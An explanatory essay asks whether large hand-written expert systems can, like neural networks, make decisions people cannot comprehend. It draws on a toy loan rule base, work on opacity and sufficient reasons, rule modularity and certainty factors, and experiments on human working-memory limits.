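# Whether large expert systems, and not only deep learning, can make decisions people cannot comprehend

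## What is an expert system, and what does it mean to comprehend its decision?

An expert system is a program that reaches decisions by applying explicit rules and facts, which its builders usually collect from human experts. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, and businesses adopted them widely in the 1980s. MYCIN, from Stanford University, advised physicians on antibiotics. XCON chose the parts needed to fill customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation computers. By the early 1990s, lenders and insurers were using expert systems to assess mortgages.

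An expert system stores its knowledge in a form that people can read and edit, separate from the program that applies it. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) illustrates this with payroll software. An ordinary payroll program contains a lot of knowledge about tax, but programmers have built it into procedures for one job and would have to recode it before the program could give tax advice. A version with explicit tax rules could also answer hypothetical questions, such as how two more deductions would change the tax due.

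*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) includes understandability in its definition of an expert system, which should also solve complex problems at an expert's level and take in new knowledge easily. Worries about incomprehensible machine decisions therefore tend to concern neural networks, whose workings nobody wrote down. A less familiar question is whether an expert system can also grow beyond human comprehension, even though people wrote every line of its knowledge. The answer depends heavily on what comprehension means.

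### Rules, facts and an engine

An expert system has three main parts. The rule base is the full set of if-then rules. The working facts are whatever the system currently holds about the case. *KR & R* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) likens this store to a database with volatile contents. The inference engine is a general program that matches the rules against the facts. *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI* (Davis and King) describes a loop in which the engine selects one rule whose conditions hold, carries out that rule's action, which changes the facts, and then selects again. When several rules match, the engine needs a policy for choosing among them, the simplest being a fixed order.

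Rules in such a system affect each other only through the shared store of facts, rather than calling one another as procedures in ordinary software do. Any rule can respond to anything another rule has put there. An author can therefore add a rule without rewriting the rest, but the text of a rule does not list the other rules it will affect.

Rules in commercial use can be plain. ADTmag's *Fannie Mae's Karma helps to get to rules* (2001) quotes one from Fannie Mae, the American company that buys mortgages from lenders: if the loan is a first mortgage and the federal government does not insure it, the loan must not exceed a set percentage of the property's value. Business staff entered such rules through an editor, which checked each for consistency with the existing rules and generated code for an expert system engine.

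### One loan decision, step by step

The following five rules make up a toy system for home loans. "Equity" here means the share of the house's value that the loan does not cover.

1. If the loan exceeds 80 percent of the value of the house, then equity is low.
2. If monthly debt payments exceed 40 percent of monthly income, then the debt burden is high.
3. If equity is low and the debt burden is high, then the risk is high.
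4. If the risk is high and savings cover fewer than six months of debt payments, then refuse the loan.
5. If no rule has refused the loan, then approve it.

The engine scans the list from the top, applies the first rule that matches and that it has not yet used, and returns to the top. It stops when it has a decision. Suppose an applicant wants $270,000 for a house worth $300,000. She earns $6,000 a month, her debt payments would come to $2,700 a month with the new loan, and she has $8,100 in savings. The run produces this trace, the record of which rules the engine applied, in what order, to reach the decision:

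| Step | Rule | Facts used | New fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule 1 | The loan is 90 percent of the house's value | Equity is low |
| 2 | Rule 2 | Debt payments are 45 percent of income | The debt burden is high |
| 3 | Rule 3 | Equity is low; the debt burden is high | The risk is high |
| 4 | Rule 4 | The risk is high; savings cover three months of payments | Refuse the loan |

The system never reaches Rule 5 in her case, but the rule's position at the bottom still matters. If it were at the top, it would immediately match every applicant, and the system would approve every loan.

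Reasoning from facts to conclusions in this way is called forward chaining, or data-directed reasoning. MYCIN mostly worked in the opposite direction, which Buchanan and Shortliffe call backward chaining, or goal-directed reasoning. A backward-chaining loan system would start with the goal of finding out whether to refuse the loan. Only Rule 4 yields a refusal, so the engine checks its conditions. High risk comes only from Rule 3, whose conditions lead back to Rules 1 and 2. Those two rules need figures that the program requests from the user.

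Forward and backward chaining both lead to refusal for this applicant, but they do not always leave the same trace. Suppose another applicant has the same debts and income but borrows only 70 percent of the house's value. The backward-chaining engine finds that equity is not low, drops Rule 3, and never requests the income. The forward-chaining engine already has all the figures, so it applies Rule 2 and records a high debt burden before approving the loan under Rule 5. Its trace therefore includes a true statement that did not affect the outcome.

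A neural network would treat the same applicant as a list of numbers. It multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through simple mathematical functions, and repeats this through several layers until it arrives at one number, such as a probability of default. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights, adjusting them in small steps over many past loans until the outputs fit the records. No weight has a label such as "equity is low", and none needs to correspond to an idea that a lender would recognise. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "foreign representation" for such cases, and contrasts it with representations that people code by hand.

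### What it can mean to comprehend a decision

The refused applicant wants to know why the system turned her down. If she can follow the four steps of the trace, she has single-decision comprehension, which means she understands why the system decided one case as it did. The bank's risk manager needs whole-system comprehension, which means understanding the system well enough to predict its decisions across cases, or the effect of changing it.

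The manager can easily understand five rules, because one sentence summarizes them: the system refuses anyone who borrows more than 80 percent, owes more than 40 percent of income and has less than six months of payments saved. Suppose the manager considers raising the limit in Rule 2 from 40 to 50 percent. Among applicants whose debts fall between the two limits, the change would help only those who also borrow more than 80 percent and have less than six months of payments saved, because the system already approves the rest. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor or rule depends on the others. The manager cannot work out the effect of the change from Rule 2 alone or from the trace of a single refusal.

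Builders of real lending systems have wanted both kinds of comprehension. GENIUS, which GE's mortgage insurance business put into nationwide use in the early 1990s, considered about one hundred attributes of each application. Golibersuch, Towne and Wiebe (1995), in *GENIUS Automated Underwriting System*, write that it had to be a "glass box" in two ways. Underwriters should get a clear explanation of each recommendation, and risk managers should be able to read the knowledge inside the system and anticipate its behaviour before a change went live. The paper estimates that the attribute values could be combined in around 10²⁴ ways, which ruled out a simple lookup table. GENIUS combined some rules with tables of numerical evidence that an algorithm fitted to experts' examples. In its first month, its approvals agreed with those of practising underwriters 98 percent of the time. That figure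 measures accuracy, and a system can be accurate even when its managers cannot foresee what an edit will do.

Knowing the rules is also different from knowing what they yield. During MYCIN's early development, two physicians stated rules at each meeting, and Shortliffe quickly wrote a working program that showed them the consequences. Buchanan and Shortliffe count this among the important reasons for the project's early success. The physicians might have worked out the consequences by hand, given time, but watching the program run evidently helped them, even though the rules were their own. The philosopher Claus Beisbart (2021) gives a purer case in *Opacity thought through*. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid lives or dies according to a very simple rule about its neighbours, yet people find it very hard to understand how the patterns on the grid arise from that rule.

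A person can also understand what a rule says without knowing why it should hold. Buchanan and Shortliffe trace collections of if-then rules back to Babylonian omen tablets. According to one omen, a man who unwittingly treads on a lizard and kills it will defeat his adversary. The rule is clear, but there is no good reason to believe it. MYCIN's rules were based on medical experience, but Bobrow and colleagues note that the program contained no physiological model of disease or of how treatment cures. A physician could see which rule connected a symptom with an infection but could not find the reason for the connection anywhere in the system. In the loan example, nothing in the rule base explains why the limit is 80 percent and not 85. For the rest of the argument, comprehending a decision means understanding how the system arrived at it, which is separate from judging whether the decision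 was good.

### Three levels of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes between the transparency of an entire model, of its components, and of the algorithm that trained it. These widely used distinctions were drawn up for machine learning models, but they also fit hand-written rules.

Simulatability concerns the entire model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human cognition is limited enough to keep the ambiguity within a few orders of magnitude. He also notes that a model can be large even when a single run through it is short. A decision tree that asks twenty yes-or-no questions in sequence can have more than a million endpoints, though each applicant answers only twenty questions.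 A person could quickly check an individual decision from such a tree but could not realistically review the whole tree.

Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have its own intuitive explanation. The loan system easily meets this standard, since every rule is an English sentence about money. Lipton warns against relying too much on decomposability. In a linear model (one that adds up weighted factors), the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency, even though the weight's label is equally readable in both cases.

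Algorithmic transparency is a property of the learning procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but Lipton wrote in 2016 that no such guarantee exists for deep networks. A rule base that people wrote by hand has no learning procedure to examine. The nearest equivalent is a record of who wrote each rule and on what grounds.

Lipton concludes from the first of these levels that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, and that "unwieldy rule lists" and deep trees could count as less transparent than fairly compact neural networks. He argues from definitions, without measurements, and compares large rule lists with small networks. Mann and colleagues treat it as obvious that hand-coded rules are objectively less opaque than a deep neural network, and they don't mention size. Both claims can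 be true, because Lipton's comparison depends on how much a person must work through, and a deep network usually has many more parts than a rule base, including parts without names.

### Opacity, secrecy and lack of training

Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. By this definition, the loan decision is opaque to the applicant when she receives a letter of refusal with no explanation, and stops being opaque once she has read the rules and the trace. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, whose computations are too fast and intricate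 for any person or team to repeat in practice. Writers now apply the idea to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. According to Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), neither users nor engineers can currently survey the steps behind an output in real time. People also couldn't keep pace with a rule engine that applied hundreds of rules in a second, but the engine can leave a trace for them to read later.

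Beisbart objects that Humphreys leaves it unclear which elements are relevant, and that knowing them all would not be enough anyway. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. Susan may still fail to see how one step depends on earlier ones, and may be unable to tell what would have happened if a step had come out differently. She lacks understanding, which Beisbart describes using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why a result came about can follow an explanation, repeat it in their own words, work out the result for a similar case with slightly different starting points, and reason back from a different result to what would have produced it. Beisbart therefore calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

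His account concerns simulations, but it also applies to a trace. The refused applicant who can recite her four steps knows what happened. She understands it if she can also tell that either having $16,200 in savings or borrowing $240,000 would have got her the loan. Understanding even this single decision takes some knowledge of the other rules, because she has to know that Rule 5 approves any application Rule 4 does not apply to.

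Two narrower terms help in comparing rule bases with neural networks. A model has inference-opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, an input leads to its output. It has training-opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say how its training data produced its parameters. Inference-opacity is a failure of whole-system comprehension, so a model could have it even if experts can explain some of its individual decisions. Training-opacity hardly arises for hand-written rules, because a person chose the thresholds. Any opacity that a hand-written rule base shares with a neural network would therefore have to be inference-opacity.

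People often fail to comprehend a decision for reasons unrelated to the system's size. If the bank keeps its five rules confidential, the applicant cannot make sense of her refusal, however simple the rules are. If the bank publishes them as program code, she may still not understand the refusal. Mann and colleagues distinguish these cases in their list of eight sources of opacity. Complexity comes from the number of a system's elements and their interactions. Intentional concealment occurs when organisations keep a system's workings secret; the paper's examples include SCHUFA, a German credit score, and COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending, both of which outsiders have tried to reverse-engineer. The list also includes the reader's lack of skills and background knowledge.

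To find the source of opacity in practice, one can first ask whether somebody is hiding the system, and then whether the relevant experts find it opaque. If the experts can follow it, lay readers lack the necessary training. If the system is open and the experts still cannot follow it, the possible sources are complexity, foreign representation, and a division of labour so fine that no expert can judge a colleague's part. Each source needs its own remedy. Disclosure ends secrecy and education supplies missing skills, but if a bank published ten thousand interacting rules to specialists, this would not reduce the number of rules or their interactions.

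Suppose a trained reader has the complete rule base, the facts of the case and a reasonable amount of time, and understands each rule and factor on its own. Can the number of rules, or the interactions among them, still prevent that reader from understanding why the system decided one case as it did? Can they also prevent the reader from understanding the whole system well enough to predict its decisions across cases, or the effect of changing a rule?

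## How can a decision escape people who understand every factor in it?

Part of the difficulty is that the number of possible cases grows much faster than the number of factors. A system with n yes-or-no factors has 2ⁿ possible cases, because each new factor doubles the number. The factors also form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and any pair might interact.

| Factors | Possible cases | Pairs that might interact |
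|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 45 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 435 |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 4,950 |

Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 cases, which a patient person could read through. Thirty produce about a billion, which would take 34 years to read at one case per second without sleep. Pairs of factors look more manageable, since a hundred factors form only 4,950 of them, but interactions can also involve three or more factors, and a hundred factors form 161,700 groups of three.

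A system with a vast number of possible cases can still be easy to comprehend. One that records thirty yes-or-no factors has over a billion cases, but if it simply approves everyone whose income exceeds a limit, a single rule describes it. To comprehend a system, people need a summary much shorter than the list of cases, and most conceivable systems have no such summary. Five factors give only 32 cases, but there are about 4.3 billion ways to mark each of those cases "approve" or "refuse". With thirty factors, most of the possible ways would take around a billion binary digits to write down, because there are too few shorter texts to give each way its own. Real rule bases are far less patternless than this, since people have to write them down. But a rule base of ten thousand rules may be the shortest summary anyone has of its decisions, and a shorter one may not exist.

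### Long reasons without interaction

Suppose a lender checks 100 factors, gives one point for each that is present, regardless of the others, and approves anyone with at least 51 points. An applicant scores 53. Why did the system approve her?

One formal way to explain a decision is to give a sufficient reason, a set of facts about the case that fixes the decision whatever the remaining facts are. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, also require that the set contain no unnecessary facts. In their example, a college admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and has at least one of an earlier application, high grades or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are low. His admission therefore has two sufficient reasons, each only two facts long: the exam with the earlier application, and the exam with the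 work experience.

The loan applicant's reasons are much longer. A sufficient reason has to guarantee 51 points even if every factor it leaves out is absent, so the shortest ones list 51 factors. She has 1,378 of these, one for each way of leaving out two of her 53 factors. No single factor is necessary, because she would still have 52 points without it. She would have to lose three factors to be refused, and there are 23,426 ways to choose the three.

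A letter listing 51 factors would be correct but nearly useless. "You scored 53 and needed 51" is short, and anyone who knows the scoring rule can predict every decision the system will make. A decision can therefore be understandable even when its sufficient reasons are long. Because the factors have equal weights, a count can summarize the decision in a way that a list of facts cannot. If the lender gave the factors a hundred different weights, the applicant's total would still fit in a sentence, but she would need the table of weights and some arithmetic to find out which factors mattered most or whether she would still qualify after losing two of them.

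Decisions with several sufficient reasons pose a separate problem, because giving only one of them can be truthful and still mislead. Darwiche and Hirth describe a second college that also admits people who passed the exam and come from a rich hometown. Susan passed, has high grades and comes from such a town. The college could truthfully tell her that she got in because of her exam and her grades, but this would hide the fact that her exam and hometown would also have been enough. With two reasons, the college can easily state both. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, counted the sufficient reasons behind 94,174 decisions by Naive Bayes classifiers, simple models that add up a separate weight of evidence from each factor. The average was about 29,200 reasons per decision, and some decisions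 reached the limit of one million at which they stopped counting.

### Factors that mean nothing alone

In the points system, each factor pushes every applicant towards approval, but when factors interact, the same factor can push some applicants towards approval and others away from it. For example, a parity rule approves an applicant if an odd number of ten factors are present. It approves 512 of the 1,024 possible cases, including half of those where the first factor is present and half of those where it is absent. Someone who knows whether nine of the factors are present can still predict the decision no better than a coin toss, so every sufficient reason for a decision has to list all ten.

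People can still understand this rule once they are told it, because they only have to count. With two factors, parity is easy to follow even without counting. Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen who has written on the sources of opacity, gives the example of a small decision tree that puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. Neither colour nor shape alone determines the class, but Søgaard reasonably treats the tree as transparent.

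A parity rule is much harder to recognise when nobody has labelled it. If each rule must go directly from the ten factors to a decision, the approvals require 512 rules with ten conditions each, and no condition can be dropped. A reader could understand every rule and still see only a long table of seemingly arbitrary combinations, unless they thought to count the factors present in each one. A better author could use an intermediate fact, such as "the count so far is odd", and need only a few dozen rules.

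Interactions milder than a parity rule, which no lender would want, can mislead in the same way. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier with three factors, X, Y and Z. It outputs yes if Z is present and X and Y are either both present or both absent. In a case with all three, removing either X or Y alone changes the decision, but removing both does not. Someone who had tested the factors only one at a time would wrongly predict that removing both changes the decision.

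### How one rule changes what another does

Rules also interact, even when each factor has a simple meaning. In the five-rule loan system, Rule 4 refuses high-risk applicants with little in savings, and Rule 5 approves everyone whom no rule has refused. Suppose the bank adds an exception that approves anyone who has banked there for ten years, and the refused applicant qualifies. If the exception is just above Rule 4, the engine reaches it first and she gets the loan, but if it is just below, she is still refused. The wording of both rules is the same in either order, yet in the first, Rule 4 no longer applies to long-standing customers.

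Chaining can spread the effects of a change further. Suppose a colleague wants loan officers to look more closely at self-employed people's accounts, and adds a rule above Rule 3: if the applicant is self-employed, then the debt burden is high. The new rule does not mention refusals, but Rule 3 combines a high debt burden with low equity to conclude that the risk is high, and Rule 4 then refuses anyone who is short of savings. Some self-employed applicants with small debts will now be refused loans. In a system of five rules, the colleague would probably notice. In a system of thousands, they would have to find every rule that uses "the debt burden is high", then every rule that uses those rules' conclusions, and so on.

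A default such as Rule 5 also makes some reasons longer than others. Suppose the bank had 500 refusal rules, each about a different defect. One matching rule and the few facts that triggered it would be enough to explain a refusal. A sufficient reason for an approval would have to include, for each of the 500 rules, a fact that blocks it.

### The myth of modularity

Early work on expert systems treated the independence of rules as a great strength. Davis and King proposed demonstrating it by repeatedly removing rules from a system, and expected many systems to keep behaving reasonably. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, first presented in 1986, Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) object that this idea of modularity combines two properties. Syntactic modularity means that an author can add or delete a rule without editing the others, and semantic modularity means that doing so doesn't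 affect whether the others are true. Rules are syntactically modular by design, but Heckerman and Horvitz argue that rules about uncertain matters are rarely semantically modular.

They accept that rules about certainties are semantically modular. If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, whatever other rules the system contains. This depends on the assumption that new information never cancels an established conclusion. Rule 5 of the loan system violates it, because "no rule has refused the loan" can stop being true when somebody adds a rule.

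MYCIN's builders represented uncertainty by giving each rule a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how much the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) says this became the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems. The system uses the same number for a rule regardless of what other information it has.

Heckerman and Horvitz's 1987 sequel, *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, uses jars of jelly beans to show why one certainty factor may not be enough for a rule. One jar contains a white and a black bean, another contains two white beans, and a third contains two black ones. You pick a jar at random and draw beans without looking inside, putting each bean back before the next draw. If the first bean is black, it rules out the all-white jar, but the probability that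 you hold the mixed jar stays at one third, so the rule "if the bean is black, the jar is the mixed one" should have a certainty factor of 0. If you had already drawn a white bean, however, the black one would prove that the jar is mixed, and the same rule should have a factor of 1.

In a more lifelike example, a neighbour phones Mr. Holmes to say she can hear a burglar alarm from the direction of his house. The alarm is good evidence of a burglary. Then Holmes hears a radio report of an earthquake. Earthquakes have set off the alarm before, so burglary becomes much less likely. An author can express this reasoning by writing a separate rule for each combination of evidence. In the version by Heckerman and Horvitz, a call without a radio report supports burglary with a certainty factor of 0.8, and a call with a report supports it with 0.1. Two more rules cover the cases without a call. But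 if Holmes has to infer the earthquake from many small clues, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of clues. Ten yes-or-no clues have 1,024 combinations, and the author would have to cover each one both with and without the call. Readers would also struggle to see from so many rules that burglaries and earthquakes both set off alarms.

Such problems are hard to avoid in practice. Heckerman and Horvitz find it difficult to imagine a field in which no question has more than two possible answers and no piece of evidence bears on more than one hypothesis. They also note that MYCIN's builders acknowledged that many of its rules lacked semantic modularity. The program's arithmetic is still clear, since it applies the same number every time, but the rules are hard for an expert to review. A physician cannot say whether 0.8 is right for one rule without considering what the other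 rules contribute, so approving every rule separately does not amount to approving the system.

Heckerman and Horvitz recommend belief networks, diagrams in which arrows connect related facts and each fact has its own table of probabilities. The table for the alarm has four rows, one for each combination of burglary and earthquake, so the whole interaction is in one place. If Holmes remembers that it is April Fools' Day and suspects a prank, he revises only the table for the phone call. But a table doubles in size with each additional yes-or-no cause. Heckerman and Shortliffe nevertheless conclude in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that the networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

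### Large systems with readable decisions

So far, size and interaction have seemed to damage both kinds of comprehension, but a person can also have one kind without the other, as with Lipton's tree of twenty questions. Even a balanced tree of depth 13 contains 8,191 yes-or-no questions and has 8,192 endings, though each applicant answers only 13 questions. A loan officer could easily follow those 13 answers and still be unable to say offhand how the tree's other decisions would change if someone replaced a question near the top.

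Real trees show a similar gap. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021), Audemard, Bellart and colleagues trained trees on 90 datasets without limiting the trees' size. For "adult", a standard dataset of census records, the trees averaged 12,934 questions and endings and used nearly 3,000 yes-or-no factors. Yet the median sufficient reason for a decision contained only 16 facts, and the longest contained 36. The smallest change that would reverse a decision typically involved four facts.

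A path through a tree often includes tests that did not matter. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) grew a smaller tree on the same census data. Its paths averaged 10.7 tests, but the shortest sufficient reasons averaged 6.8 facts, so about a third of the tests on a typical path were not needed to explain the outcome.

Reading a single path explains a decision only to a limited extent. In the trees by Audemard and colleagues, at least one census decision had more than 10²⁵ sufficient reasons. For a typical decision, seven facts appeared in every sufficient reason and 263 appeared in at least one. A reason with 16 facts correctly explains the tree's decision, but another correct explanation might share only seven of those facts.

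A tree's decisions are readable because each answer eliminates all the other branches, and nothing in those branches can overrule the result. Rewriting the depth-13 tree as 8,192 if-then rules would keep this advantage, since exactly one rule would match each applicant. A rule base of the same size would lack it if its rules overlapped, overrode one another and fed into long chains. Whether a single decision is readable therefore depends on how the rules are organised as well as how many there are.

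### Is size enough to make a system opaque?

Søgaard proposes testing whether a property causes opacity by adding it, in the most natural way, to a model that people already find transparent, such as a small decision tree or a small Naive Bayes classifier. If the model turns opaque, that property is enough to cause opacity. He prefers this to removing properties from a neural network, because a network might have several sources of opacity, and removing one would leave the others. Similarly, shortening the long sentences in a book on a difficult topic does not make the book easy.

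Søgaard concludes that adding size does make a model opaque. Most readers could not follow a decision tree with thousands or millions of nested conditions, even though each condition is plain. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) describes a similar loss of transparency. A small tree is simulatable, and a larger one is only decomposable. If the tree is larger still and the relations among its factors are complex, only the algorithm that built it remains transparent.

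Søgaard considers five properties suspected of causing opacity and finds that only size is sufficient for inference-opacity. He does not think size produces training-opacity, because each number in even an enormous Naive Bayes model is still a simple statistic of the training data. He also suggests that no small model is inference-opaque, but admits he cannot prove it.

Søgaard argues that even a Naive Bayes model can use too many factors for a person to comprehend its decisions. Many machine learning researchers would disagree, because the model treats its factors as independent, so a person can read the parameters one by one, however many there are. Søgaard's example is film reviews. A favourable 50-word review might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a person can see that the four outweigh the two. A 100-word review might contain eight and four. As reviews get longer,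 the relevant words eventually outnumber what anyone can hold in short-term memory, and listing them no longer explains the verdict.

The points system supports him on this. A reader can check all 100 factors individually, but the shortest complete reason still includes 51 of them. Checking factors one by one is useful in an additive model, since a weight that looks wrong is wrong in every case. It is much less useful when factors interact. In the parity rule, a reader can learn nothing from any factor on its own, and in a chained rule base, the consequences of a line depend on other lines.

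A better reply is that most decisions may have a short reason, even in a large model. Marques-Silva and colleagues proved that a computer can quickly find a shortest sufficient reason for any linear model by adding facts in order of how much each protects the decision. That reason may still be long, but people might settle for slightly less than certainty. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a model with 1,000 factors, one worth 1,000 points and the rest worth one point each. Approval requires 1,250 points. For an applicant who has every factor, the shortest sufficient reason contains 251 facts. Yet the most valuable factor alone gives a better than 99.9999 percent chance of approval if each of the others is as likely to be present as absent.

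This approach helps most when a few factors dominate. In the 51-of-100 system, listing 17 of the applicant's factors, rather than the 51 needed for certainty, gives about 96 percent assurance, but 17 is still a long list. The approach does not help at all with the parity rule, because listing nine of the ten facts gives only 50 percent assurance. These probabilities are calculated by assuming that the unlisted facts are independent and evenly split, which will not be true of real applicants. Facts about real people constrain each other, and according to *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021), taking known constraints into account never lengthens the shortest reasons and sometimes shortens them.

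Measurements give this reply considerable support, though not in every case. Izza and colleagues tested Naive Bayes models on ten datasets, the largest with 37 factors. On one 37-factor dataset, sufficient reasons averaged about 12 facts. When the researchers accepted 90 percent assurance and aimed for seven facts or fewer, the average fell to about five, but they missed the target in 36 percent of cases. Among the trees studied by Audemard and colleagues, the shortest reason for one decision about advertisements contained 99 facts. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) reports a general view that sufficient reasons are usually too big in practice. It also proves that for trees, in the worst case, it is hard even to approximate the size of the smallest reason that meets a chosen level of assurance. But Audemard and colleagues usually found the shortest exact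 reasons within a second.

Even if every decision had a short reason, people would only understand the decisions individually, whereas inference-opacity concerns what a model does in general. A manager could read a clear reason for each of a thousand decisions by the depth-13 tree and still be unable to predict the effect of changing the tree. In that respect, Søgaard's conclusion still holds despite the reply, although his film-review example does not establish it because it concerns explaining single verdicts.

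His claim needs qualifying, because the number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a system is to comprehend. The difficulty depends on the length of the shortest accurate description people can use. If the points system had a million equal factors and approved anyone with more than half of them, it would have a million parameters, but one sentence would still describe it completely. Søgaard's own remedy for opacity, replacing a large model with a smaller approximation, relies on the same distinction, and he notes that shorter approximations tend to be less faithful. A rule base of thousands of separate exceptions and thresholds is much harder to shorten than a million equal points. Anyone who drops an exception to shorten it will mispredict the decisions for the people that exception covers.

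## How many factors can people combine before they lose track?

A short description of a system is useful only if people can keep its parts in mind at once. Psychologists have measured how many parts people can manage, and computer scientists have studied how people work with small rule sets, trees and formulas. Some of their experiments test whether people can predict an output, while others measure how fast people answer, which rules they find convincing, or how well they perform a task after reading the rules.

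### Variables that people must consider together

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, showed people bar graphs of made-up data and asked them to complete sentences describing the interactions. In a two-way interaction, for example, savings might improve the chance of a loan more for the self-employed than for employees. In a three-way interaction, that difference in benefit might be larger in cities than in villages. In a four-way interaction, the difference between cities and villages might be larger for first-time buyers than for other people. Nobody can solve such a problem one variable at a time, because each comparison is between the results of other comparisons.

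The participants were 30 academics who, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), regularly interpreted data of this type. Their accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five they did no better than chance. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford recalls a typical comment on the four-variable problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." He and his colleagues concluded that people can process at most about four related variables at once.

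This limit applies only to variables that interact. A person can check a hundred equally weighted factors by counting them one at a time. The task was also harder than most everyday problems, because the researchers chose unfamiliar material that participants could not easily simplify. But people who exceed the limit do not always notice. Halford warns that overloaded workers may simplify the task by leaving something out, and then make the wrong decision. Someone reading a rule base could also leave something out and believe they had understood it.

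Memory has a similar limit. Cowan's *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the central memory store of young adults at three to five meaningful items. An item can contain several smaller ones, so people may be able to hold twelve digits in mind if they group them as 911, 007, 101 and 123. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, which gives that example, also reports that capacity depends on the material. People can recall around eight digits or six concrete words, but only one or two shaded cubes. Three to five is a rough guide, because psychologists still debate how to define and measure the limit, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* explains.

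*Planning Following Stroke* describes two ways people get around these limits. They can split a task into smaller parts and do them in succession (segmentation), or treat several variables as one (chunking). A driver who reads the speedometer, for instance, does not have to think about distance and time. But a driver who knows only that reading cannot work out how it would change if the same trip took longer.

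Expert systems help readers do both. The refusal in the five-rule loan system depends on five figures, but the reader never has to consider them all at once, because Rule 3 mentions only two intermediate facts, "equity is low" and "the debt burden is high". The reader can follow the trace in small steps, but to predict the effect of a higher income, they have to go back to the figures behind "the debt burden is high" and trace its consequences through the later rules. Chunking makes a single decision easier to follow, but it can hide what the manager needs to know about the whole system.

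### Working through small models

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of three models by hand: a decision tree, a small neural network, and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. The models had two to five numerical inputs, and the worksheets provided required only basic arithmetic. After finding the output for one case, participants had to say what it would be if one input changed slightly, this time without blanks for a new calculation.

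The researchers analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had made a full effort. Someone guessing would get each task right 50 percent of the time and both right 25 percent of the time.

| Model | Original case correct | Changed case correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
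| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

For the changed case, participants' answers about neural networks were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. About a third of participants made at least one mistake even with decision trees, which only required them to compare numbers and follow branches.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to reach each output. In one of their trees, an answer at depth 5 takes 17 operations and one at depth 10 takes 32. People took longer as the number of operations rose. Their accuracy clearly fell only for trees, perhaps because the other models covered a narrower range of operation counts. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. But the researchers tested no trees or regressions of that size, so they could not tell whether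 people failed because of the number of operations or the type of model.

Rule sets require less arithmetic. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran six experiments with rules about which foods or medicines suited aliens. The aliens were imaginary so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. With all the rules in view, participants chose a suitable food or medicine, checked a suggested one, or decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the suggestion was right.

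The researchers varied the rule sets in three ways. In some experiments, they changed the size, from two to ten rules, with two or five terms in each conclusion. In others, they introduced one to five new concepts, each standing for a combination of conditions. In the rest, they changed how often the facts of the case appeared among the rules.

New concepts slowed people down most. Each added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, compared with about one second for each extra rule. Repeating the facts had no significant effect. Surprisingly, giving a concept its own name and definition, rather than spelling it out in the rules, slowed people down by about eight seconds in the food experiment and 13 in the medical one.

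This result seems to count against intermediate facts, which can shorten a parity rule from hundreds of lines to a few dozen. Whether a new name helps probably depends on how much reading it saves. Looking up a definition is extra work when a rule set is already short, but worthwhile if the definition replaces hundreds of lines. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether the result holds for concepts that are more familiar or that the rules use more often.

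The researchers found no significant effect of complexity on accuracy, whereas Slack and colleagues did find one with their trees. They attribute this to having told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people took more time on harder rules. Participants did make significantly more errors on questions about a changed fact than on questions that simply asked for an output. The researchers excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left only 367 of 900 recruits. The results therefore describe people who could already handle simple logic, and are little evidence about the majority who could not.

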